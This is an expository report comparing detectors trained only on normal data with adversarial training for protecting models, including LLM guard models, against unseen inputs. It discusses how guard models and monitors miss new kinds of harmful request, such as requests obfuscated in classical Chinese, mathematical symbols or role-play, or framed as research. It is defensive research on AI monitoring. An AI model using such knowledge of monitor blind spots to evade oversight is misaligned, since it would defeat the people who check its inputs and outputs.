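# Training only on normal data versus adversarial training for protecting models against unseen inputs

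## Unseen inputs and the two ways to prepare for them

A machine learning model is trained on a fixed collection of examples and then used on inputs that nobody selected. Some of those inputs resemble nothing in the collection, and some come from people who want the model to fail. Developers have two main ways to prepare. They can train on attacks, collected from use or generated for the purpose, and rely on the training generalizing to new ones. Or they can train a detector only on examples of acceptable use and flag whatever departs from them. Axelsson (1999) recounts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that computer security researchers in the 1980s already distinguished systems that flag unusual behaviour from systems that look for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, and that by 1988 some were proposing to combine the two.

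On 30 March 2026, Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, deployed a guard model, a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot). It had been trained on about 200,000 records labelled safe or unsafe. Users then sent undisguised requests for help with gambling, such as how to size a bankroll or cheat at a particular game, and the model missed them because its training data contained nothing similar. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the deployed model on examples drawn mostly from live traffic. It caught 42.58% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 17.79% of the harmless ones. A later version, whose training data included 2,740 synthetic examples on gambling, caught 98.88% and wrongly flagged 1.50%. A round of this training took about 16 hours, but it could start only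 after somebody had noticed the gap.

Other guard models have the same weakness, to very different degrees. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, and all ten did worse on the 145 prompts written for the study than on prompts from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or business, so they may also have been harder, which probably explains some of the drop.

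### What counts as unseen

An unseen input is an input of a kind absent from the data used to train the model or its safeguard. An ordinary classifier has no label for such an input. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that cannot correctly classify a picture of a fish because its training data contained no fish. The model's confidence is not a dependable warning either, because models can assign misleading confidence values to samples unlike those in training, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

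Many unseen inputs have nothing to do with attackers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) lists broken sensors, gradual drift in the data and training sets that do not cover every situation, alongside examples constructed to mislead the classifier.

A new variant of a known attack is much easier to handle than a new kind of attack. Before Sangfor retrained its guard model on gambling requests, every gambling request was a new kind of attack for the model. After the retraining, a baccarat question it had not seen was only a variant. Whether an input is unseen therefore depends on the training data as much as on the input.

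Ming and colleagues distinguish attacks that are new in form from those that are new in content. Rewriting a request for explosives in classical Chinese changes only its form, while the gambling requests were worded ordinarily but involved an unfamiliar harm. A guard model can miss harmful requests when the content is new and flag harmless ones when the form is new. Sangfor's let most of the gambling requests through, but when requests were wrapped in role-play, it flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones along with 97.38% of the harmful ones.

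Unseen inputs can also be harmless. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. A guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with a detector that measures distance from the training examples raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili samples to the detector's training data reduced that share to 7.6%.

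The border between a variant and a new kind of attack is partly a matter of judgement, so careful experimenters remove a whole kind, called a held-out family, from the training data and use it only for testing. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models for this reason, since off-the-shelf ones have trained on vast safety datasets and few failures are sure to be new to them. One of their guard models caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds present in training, but an average of 38.8% across seven held-out kinds of failure.

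### The two strategies

Developers who train on attacks collect them from logs, published research and staff paid to break the system, or generate them with another program, then label them and train the model on them. How well this protects against unseen attacks depends on how far the training transfers. In one round of retraining, Ming and colleagues added examples of requests rewritten in classical Chinese. They measured the effect by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 74.84 to 93.96 on a separately produced set of attacks using the same technique. On requests hidden in mathematical symbols, a technique not yet in the training data, it fell slightly, from 57.95 to 57.40. This result covers only one small model and one round, but it illustrates the concern that training on attacks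 may help with variants of a known technique and not with a different kind of attack.

The alternative starts from normal data, meaning examples of acceptable, expected inputs with no attacks or failures among them. Developers fit a novelty detector to these examples. The detector gives high scores to inputs unlike them and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should come from "deeply understanding what is safe" rather than from a catalogue of harms. They fitted their detector to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. With this approach, nobody has to predict the next attack, but the score measures unfamiliarity, so somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar input is harmful. Sangfor uses this type of score alongside its guard model. When at least 30 unfamiliar conversations form a cluster,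 staff judge whether they mark a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

Such methods go by several names, including one-class classification, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection. Salehi and colleagues find that these fields share most of their ideas but differ in their set-ups and tests, for instance in whether the normal data come in one class or many. This report calls them all novelty detectors. Some also train on a set of abnormal examples, a technique called outlier exposure.

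Feng and colleagues distinguish a guard model's score, which measures whether an input is safe, from a novelty detector's score, which measures whether the input resembles its training data.

The strategies usually act in different places, too. Adversarial training, the best-known way of training on attacks, changes the model itself so that it gives the right answer: a stop sign with stickers on it should still come out as a stop sign. A novelty detector stands beside the model and leaves its answers as they were. Hendrickx and colleagues call this arrangement a separated rejector, and write the whole system $m$ as

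$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{no prediction} & \text{if } r(x) \le 0 \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the model and $r$ is the rejector, here the novelty detector with its threshold. The detector can be bolted onto any existing model, which is a real convenience. But it shares no information with that model, so it cannot learn from the model's mistakes, and the most it can do with a strange input is flag or reject it. For a chatbot that may be enough. A car approaching the altered stop sign needs the correct reading, and an alarm alone does not supply one.

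### Training on attacks in a narrow and a broad sense

Guard models are also trained on attacks, but like novelty detectors, they run alongside the main model and can only flag or block. "Training on attacks" therefore covers two rather different practices, training the main model itself and training a separate guard model.

In the narrow sense, adversarial training means training a model on the worst perturbations that a search finds within a defined set. These perturbations produce adversarial examples, inputs built or altered on purpose to make a model fail. Each step starts from an ordinary training example, such as a photograph. A search looks for the change that most increases the model's error, within limits such as a maximum shift in each pixel. The model then trains on the altered photograph with its correct label. The search runs again after each update because the updated model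 has different weak points. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proven resilient against adversarial examples, and adds that stronger attacks during training yield a more resilient model. It also notes that adversarial training requires heavy computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

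In the broad sense, training on attacks means any training that uses labelled attacks or harmful examples, including the training of guard models. It does not require searching for attacks that work against the current model, and the collection of attacks may stay fixed for months.

The two senses protect against different things. Adversarial training that uses a search prepares a model for inputs that the search can find within the defined set. A search limited to small perturbations of innocent prompts would never have found Sangfor's gambling requests. A labelled collection can include gambling, or anything else that somebody has thought of, but it gives no assurance against an opponent who probes the finished model for its weakest point.

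This distinction matters because most published comparisons are between novelty detectors and adversarial training in the broad sense. *Trust The Typical*, for instance, compares its detector with other novelty detectors and with classifiers trained on labelled harm, including guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard and commercial moderation services. A win or loss against those classifiers is weak evidence of how a novelty detector would compare with a model hardened by adversarial training in the narrow sense.

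### How to measure a detector

Guard models and novelty detectors both give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks or failures that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so both are needed to judge a detector. For example, a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

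The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so researchers often also report a single point on the curve. FPR@95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful inputs, and lower is better. Feng and colleagues instead fix the false-positive rate at 1% on familiar, safe conversations and report the detection rate.

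None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, but the frequency of attacks matters a great deal in deployment. For example, a detector with a 45% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate might receive 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Those rates are realistic for unseen failures, since the best combinations of guard model and novelty detector tested by Feng and colleagues had about the same rates.

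| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector catches 45 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. Of 1,044 alarms, about 4% are real. That share is the precision, and with $\pi$ for the proportion of attacks, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate, it follows from

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

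Catching more attacks would barely improve precision. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks at the same false-positive rate, precision would be only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still detecting 45% of attacks would raise precision to 31%.

On a test set made up half of attacks, the original detector would look excellent, with a precision of 98%. Test sets with roughly that share of attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for noticing when an attacker has taken over an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or payment services. In test sets that included both normal and abnormal examples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC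 of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

Axelsson had made the same argument about computer intrusions, assuming a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond to them.

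The 999 false alarms in the worked example may also be an underestimate for a novelty detector, because the 1% rate comes from familiar harmless inputs. If one harmless input in a hundred were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, and the detector flagged 98.4% of those, false alarms would roughly double to about 1,970. If it flagged only 7.6% of them, the Swahili rate after the 20 added samples, there would be about 1,065 false alarms.

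## The case for learning only what is normal

A developer who fits a novelty detector to normal data accepts that unfamiliar but harmless inputs will set it off. The case for paying that price is that nobody can collect enough attacks to prepare for the next one. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible inputs is too large to search.
2. Attackers choose where in that space to strike.
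3. Where a classifier had no training data, nothing constrains its output.
4. Normal data are plentiful and comparatively compact.
5. The defender should therefore model what is normal and flag everything else.

Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Trust The Typical* that an attacker needs only a new kind of prompt that a safety classifier's training data lacked, while the defender has to keep extending a list of harms. They write that legitimate requests, however varied on the surface, "occupy a relatively concentrated region" of the space in which a language model represents meaning.

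### The size of the input space

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, counts the texts that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows. For a text of just 20 tokens, about one sentence, the number is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

A developer who tested a trillion of these every second would need about $3 \times 10^{74}$ years to test them all. An attacker needs only one failure, and a model that failed on only one in a trillion would still have about $10^{82}$ of them.

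Stephen Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, calls such input spaces "beyond hyper-astronomically large". Developers can only search them by rules of thumb, so they will always miss some failures. Casper nonetheless proposes a broader form of adversarial training, in which the model trains under stresses greater than any it should meet in use, much as engineers may design a building to carry five times its maximum load.

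Attacks on chatbots are also harder to search for than attacks on image classifiers. A program can look for the most damaging small change to a photograph, but someone attacking a language model can write any text and sometimes retrain the model. According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), people increasingly devise these attacks by hand, and defenders cannot search for strong attacks automatically. Adversarial training in the narrow sense depends on that automatic search.

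The count alone is weaker evidence against training on attacks than it seems. Almost all of those $10^{93}$ texts are gibberish, and models learn from a tiny sample and generalize. The novelty detector in *Trust The Typical* has to do the same, judging every possible prompt by a limited collection of safe ones. If the number of possible texts ruled out learning from examples, it would rule out both strategies. The success of training on attacks depends instead on how many kinds of attack there are and how far training on one kind helps with another. If new attacks mostly recombine old ones, as advocates of adversarial training hold, the number of kinds may be manageable.

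Casper's own experiments offer some evidence of such transfer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) altered a model's internal activations during training instead of its inputs. Activations represent an input in a more compressed form, so a change there may trigger a failure for which nobody has yet found an input. They trained an image classifier this way and attacked it with 18 methods kept out of training. The new method improved the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries in text, tested on attacks that people had written, the advantage was only 1.1%. In the image test, ordinary adversarial training left most of the saved versions of the model more vulnerable to the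 held-out attacks than the model had been before the training.

Training can therefore help against attacks that it did not include, but it helps unevenly. Ganguly and colleagues could fairly reply that their case requires only that transfer is unreliable and that developers cannot tell in advance where it will fail, and so does not depend on literal enumeration. The sharp drop that Feng and colleagues measured when they tested their guard models on held-out kinds of failure supports that claim better than any count of token sequences does.

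### Open space risk

The premise about unconstrained outputs has a formal version in open-set recognition, the study of how classifiers handle classes absent from their training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes a support vector machine trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It places a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals, as far as possible from both groups. The classifier labels anything on the dogs' side a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is also labeled a dog.

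Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known data open space, because there is no good basis there for assigning the label. They define open space risk as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from all of those examples. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a simple definition of "far", which is farther than some radius $r$ from every training example.

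To illustrate the measure, suppose that a single feature runs from −10 to 10, with the training dogs between 1 and 2 and the frogs and birds between −2 and −1. For simplicity, only the range from 1 to 2 counts as known to contain dogs. A boundary at 0 assigns everything from 0 to 10 to the dogs. Nine of those ten units contain no known dogs, so the open space risk is 0.9. Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary on the far side of the class. Placing it at 3 shrinks the accepted region to three units and lowers the risk to 0.67. Tighter boundaries lower the risk further but start to exclude real dogs, so their method minimizes a weighted sum of open space risk and error on the training data.

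A guard model is dangerous when it labels open space, the region far from its training data, as "safe". Sangfor's guard model let the gambling requests through this way. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, argues that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a "garbage" class to the classifier is enough to handle such cases, because the classifier may not be uncertain about unknown inputs.

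However, volume is a crude measure of danger, especially in the high-dimensional spaces that modern models use. In 1,024 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 26,600. A detector whose accepted region extended only 1% beyond a ball of normal data would therefore have an open space risk of 0.99996. Even so high a value may mean very little, because real inputs do not spread evenly through the volume. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition, and it assumes that, without information, every label is equally likely.

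Calling classifiers "unconstrained" in open space also overstates the problem. A guard model that still catches some unsafe conversations of held-out kinds is applying something it learned from the kinds it was trained on. Supporters of training only on normal data can reply that its detection rate is an average over several kinds of failure, and an attacker can choose a kind it detects less often. The classifier's behavior in open space may be sensible, but nobody has checked it.

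A second difficulty is that training only on normal data does not by itself stop a system from accepting inputs in open space. Scheirer and colleagues note that a linear one-class support vector machine, which learns from a single class, still accepts half of the whole space. Salehi and colleagues describe a neural network method, Deep SVDD, that can map every input to the same point if trained for too long, which makes normal and abnormal inputs indistinguishable. Protection comes from limiting the region the system accepts, and Scheirer and colleagues set that limit using known examples of what the class is not, such as frogs and birds. Open space risk is therefore a good reason to limit what a safeguard accepts, but a much weaker reason to leave attacks out of its training.

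### How compact normal use is

Scheirer and colleagues think it somewhat reasonable to assume that a developer can gather examples of the class of interest. But they quote Zhou and Huang's line that "each negative example is negative in its own way". Applied to safety, this would mean that acceptable requests have much more in common than harmful ones do.

Ganguly and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that safe text is compact. They converted 10,000 safe texts into points in 1,024-dimensional space and measured each point's distance from the average. Ninety per cent of the points lay in a thin shell around the average, and the distances closely followed a theoretical distribution whose standard deviation is about 2% of its mean. They also found that 500 safe examples were enough for their detector to perform well on most tests.

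The shell is weak evidence. Any roughly bell-shaped cloud of points forms one in 1,024 dimensions, so a collection of harmful texts could form one as well. The shape of the safe cloud doesn't show whether harmful texts lie somewhere else, which is what a defender needs to know. The small number of examples is more impressive, but the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The result shows that a few hundred examples can describe a fixed body of safe text, but it is less informative about future requests from real users.

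Normal use is open-ended too, and it changes. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) gives examples of innocent road scenes, such as birds on the road, fog, a group of people in costume, or an ambulance in front of a green light. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) mentions hospitals, where the patient population or protocol may change for a medical image classifier. For a chatbot open to the public, every new language, product or news event brings requests unlike the earlier ones. Defining safe use may then be as hard as listing harms, because "safe" covers everything that people might reasonably ask.

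Defenders of the approach can reasonably argue that updating it takes little effort. Examples of new normal use arrive with ordinary traffic, and a few may be enough, as the 20 Swahili samples were for Feng and colleagues. Somebody still has to notice the problem first, just as somebody at Sangfor had to notice the gambling requests. But a wrongly blocked request may be easier to notice than a missed attack, because the blocked user may well complain, while a successful attacker has reason to keep quiet.

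Normal use is much more compact for some products than for others. An assistant that answers questions about one company's leave policy has a narrow range of normal requests, and a developer could probably describe it from a few thousand examples. A general-purpose chatbot has no such range, so the premise is weakest there.

### What normal data alone can guarantee

Suppose that normal data are as plentiful as anyone could wish. Learning theory offers a way to ask whether that would be enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a method that trains on normal data only and then meets a mixture of normal and abnormal inputs. If $\alpha$ is the weight given to abnormal inputs, the error to minimize is

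$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}} + \alpha R^{\text{out}}$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on normal inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on abnormal ones. Detection is learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable value as the normal data grow, for every combination of normal and abnormal inputs under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that when every combination is possible, no method can do this, except in the trivial case where there is no choice of detector to make.

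The trouble comes from overlap between normal and abnormal inputs. In a simplified example, a detector sees only the topic of a request. Half of the normal requests are about cooking and half about chemistry, and at test time half of all requests are attacks. If every attack is about chemistry, the best rule is to flag chemistry, which is wrong for 25% of requests. If every attack is about cooking, the best rule is to flag cooking, which is also wrong for 25%. The normal data are identical in both cases, so they give no basis for choosing between the two rules. Flagging chemistry when the attacks are about cooking is wrong for 75% of requests. For any rule, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, no matter how much normal data is available.

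Fang and colleagues prove that even if no input could be both normal and abnormal, detection is not learnable with detectors that have limited capacity and can accept infinitely many inputs as normal. This is surprising because limited capacity is usually what makes supervised learning possible. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so the problem is not only where to set the threshold.

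If the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for text of limited length, detection from a single normal class can be learnable, but only if the method can choose from almost every conceivable detector. A detector that accepted only the inputs it had already seen would eventually satisfy the theorem, but it would first have to see nearly every normal input. That might take very long, given how many texts are possible with even 20 tokens.

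Garov and Chaudhuri show that even with unlimited capacity, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap but may lie arbitrarily close together. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are abnormal. If one input in ten is abnormal, the bound is 9%, while a detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 10%.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that a simple method works if abnormal inputs always lie more than a known distance from normal ones. The method draws a ball of that radius around each normal example, accepts any input that falls inside a ball and flags the rest. It never accepts an abnormal input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar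 guarantees without a minimum distance if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly enough.

Covering normal data could still take an impractical number of examples. Cutting a cube into smaller cubes half as wide gives 8 pieces in three dimensions and about $10^{308}$ in 1,024, so the argument from the size of the input space also applies to normal data. Real text probably varies in far fewer than 1,024 independent ways, which would help explain how a few hundred examples could be enough for Ganguly and colleagues.

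None of this favours training on attacks. The usual guarantees for supervised learning assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and an unseen kind of attack by definition does not. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that novelty detectors work in practice because real data and test collections have convenient properties, such as a clear distance between the familiar and the unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from normal ones in both subject and style, though they expect no single algorithm to work everywhere. Photographs of unrelated objects can be this different by accident, but an attacker who learns which requests get through has a reason to imitate them, and the difference may then disappear.

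## How a detector is built from normal data alone

Building a novelty detector consists largely of choosing how to measure distance, and that choice partly determines whether normal and abnormal inputs lie clearly apart. *Image Anomalies* (2018), a review of detection methods for images, lists three things every detector must do: model the normal background, measure how far an input departs from it, and set a threshold. Before any of these, the developer has to choose a representation, the list of numbers that stands for each input.

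### From examples to a threshold

For an image, the simplest representation is the brightness of every pixel. For text, developers usually use an encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Salehi and colleagues note that two samples can have similar pixels but very different learned representations. The choice of representation therefore determines which differences the detector can detect. A count of characters would place a request in classical Chinese far from its English translation, while a good multilingual encoder would place them close together.

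Next, the developer fits a model to the normal examples and uses it to score how unusual new inputs are. The developer sets the threshold for flagging an input using normal examples kept out of the fitting, because the model gives the examples it was fitted to misleadingly low scores. For a false-positive rate of 1%, a developer with 1,000 held-out examples could set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, though by chance the true rate might be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Lower false-positive rates require many more examples. Axelsson's intrusion detector would need a threshold that only about one normal input in 100,000 exceeds, and setting it reliably would take a million or more held-out examples.

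A developer can use normal data to set the false-positive rate in this way, at least while normal use stays the same. They cannot estimate the detection rate from the same data, because that rate depends on attacks they have not seen.

### One-class support vector machines

Some detectors learn only a boundary around the normal data. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed the best-known of these, the one-class support vector machine. It looks for a simple region that a new normal input will fall outside with no more than a chosen probability. Given $n$ normal examples $x_i$, the method solves

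$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i-\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The function $\phi$ maps each input into a new space, where $w$ and $\rho$ define a flat boundary. Minimizing the expression pushes that boundary as far from the origin as possible while keeping most of the examples on the far side. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far an example falls short of the boundary, and $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the expression penalizes these shortfalls. At most a fraction $\nu$ of the training examples fall short of the boundary, and at least a fraction $\nu$ are used to define it. With 1,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 fall short and at least 50 define the boundary.

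The finished detector flags an input $x$ when the following score is negative:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho, \qquad k(x_i,x)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for every example that does not help define the boundary. The kernel $k$ measures similarity, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Far from all the examples, the sum approaches 0 and the detector flags the input, so this version avoids the fault of the linear one, which accepts half of the whole space. If $\gamma$ is too high, the detector accepts little except near-copies of the training examples, and if it is too low, it also accepts the gaps between separate clusters of normal inputs. A developer with no abnormal examples has little information for choosing $\gamma$.

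### Mahalanobis distance

A simpler approach summarizes the normal data by their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an input from the average is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the normal data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose that normal inputs have two independent features and follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution centred at the origin, with variances of 4 and 1. The standard deviations are then 2 and 1, so the point (4, 0) has a distance of 2, while (0, 3.5) has a distance of 3.5.

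For a Gaussian with two features, the share of normal inputs beyond a Mahalanobis distance $t$ from the centre is $e^{-t^2/2}$. Flagging 1% of normal inputs therefore requires a threshold of $\sqrt{2\ln 100}$, or about 3.03. The detector flags (0, 3.5) and accepts (4, 0), although (0, 3.5) is nearer to the centre in ordinary distance. By Mahalanobis distance, about 13.5% of normal inputs are at least as far out as (4, 0), compared with 0.2% for (0, 3.5).

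Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Ordinary distance from the average separated them with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.944. The safe texts all came from Alpaca, a single collection of instructions. When the researchers mixed several collections of safe text and used six standard sets of toxic or hateful messages, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73. A single bell-shaped cloud probably describes one collection much better than several, so the method is again better suited to products with a narrow range of normal use.

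Having many features also makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. With 1,024 features, the developer has to estimate 524,800 separate values. When Ganguly and colleagues tried to estimate a separate covariance matrix around each safe example, the resulting ellipsoids became so elongated that detection was close to guessing.

### Reconstruction error and perplexity

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on normal data and use the difference between the input and the rebuilt version as the score. Salehi and colleagues point out that this assumes the network will rebuild new normal inputs about as well as those it trained on, and abnormal ones worse. Neither assumption always holds. Even if an autoencoder reproduces a normal image perfectly, shifting the image by a single pixel can produce a high error.

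A very small autoencoder shows how abnormal inputs can go undetected. Suppose all normal inputs lie on the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the network compresses each input to its position along that line. It rebuilds the point (0.5, −0.5) as (0, 0), which gives a squared error of 0.5. But it rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, even though that point is far from every normal example, because it has learned the direction in which normal data vary but not the limits of their range.

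For text, a language model supplies a ready-made score. It assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Strings of random characters have a very high perplexity, but fluent harmful requests usually don't, so perplexity would probably have been little help in detecting Sangfor's gambling requests. The "normal data" here are the language model's training data, which for a general model include plenty of harmful text. Developers can instead train a second copy of the model on acceptable text and compare the probabilities the two models give an input. But this requires running both models,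 and Ganguly and colleagues point out that it also assumes the original model covers all the anomalies.

### The assumption about abnormal inputs

None of these methods requires an example of an attack, but setting a threshold on density, or how closely normal inputs are packed around a point, amounts to assuming what attacks look like. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) start from the assumption that anomalies are "not concentrated" and show that finding the regions of high density is a binary classification problem.

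The argument is short. Let $h(x)$ be the density of normal inputs, measured relative to a background spread evenly over the space, and let $\rho$ be the threshold. Mix normal inputs with points drawn from the background, in the proportion of 1 to $\rho$. The probability that an input $x$ from this mixture is normal is

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

The probability that an input $x$ is normal rather than background exceeds one half exactly when its density $h(x)$ is above the threshold $\rho$. The best possible classifier for separating normal data from the uniform background therefore accepts the same inputs as a detector that thresholds the density. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) uses this equivalence to turn detection from normal data alone into a classification problem.

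In the two-feature example, a developer could scatter artificial points evenly over a square 35 units wide and train a classifier to tell them from an equal number of normal inputs. An ideal classifier would have its boundary at a Mahalanobis distance of 3.03, almost the same as the 1% threshold. If the same number of artificial points covered a square 100 units wide, the boundary would move out to about 3.65, and the classifier would accept (0, 3.5). Setting the threshold on held-out normal data avoids the need to choose the size of the square, but it still assumes that abnormal inputs are spread evenly.

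The meaning of "evenly" also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a detector looks only at the length of a message, and the normal density is 0.0005 per character at 10 characters and 0.00002 per character at 1,000. The longer message is more unusual. If the developer uses the natural logarithm of the length instead, the density at each point is multiplied by the length, giving 0.005 for the short message and 0.02 for the long one. The short message is now more unusual. An even spread over lengths is not even over their logarithms, so choosing a representation also means guessing where attacks will fall.

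The uniform assumption has a reasonable case behind it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that, for regions defined by density, finding the high-density regions is equivalent to finding the smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data. Someone who knows nothing about attacks might well choose the smallest region. But an attacker who imitates ordinary requests does not spread attacks evenly. Even where the assumption holds, it may not be enough to choose a rule. In the earlier example with equal numbers of cooking and chemistry requests, the normal density is the same for both topics, so density gives no reason to flag either.

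Generating the uniform background is rarely practical in many dimensions, because almost none of the artificial points would fall near the normal data. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) therefore recommends estimating the boundary directly instead of classifying against uniform noise. However, both that paper and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) find that real images are a far more useful background for deep networks than noise.

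### How Trust the Typical works

The detector in *Trust The Typical* combines several of these ideas. It adapts the image method from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), which uses three image encoders. The text version uses three text encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and rescales each embedding to length 1.

The safe examples come from public collections of instructions and conversations. The main text of the paper lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and an appendix adds Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The authors elsewhere describe hh-rlhf as containing extensive toxic content, even among its "safe" responses. If hh-rlhf was in the mixture, the training data were less clean than the claim of no harmful examples suggests.

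The developers split the safe prompts into two halves. One half serves as the reference set, and the other stands in for new prompts, so that the developers can see what the measurements look like when every prompt is safe. Around each prompt they draw a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour within its own set. For every new prompt, they then compute four features from each encoder's embeddings:

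| Feature | What it measures | What sets the size of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball | Other reference prompts |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the new prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts | Other reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball | Other new prompts |
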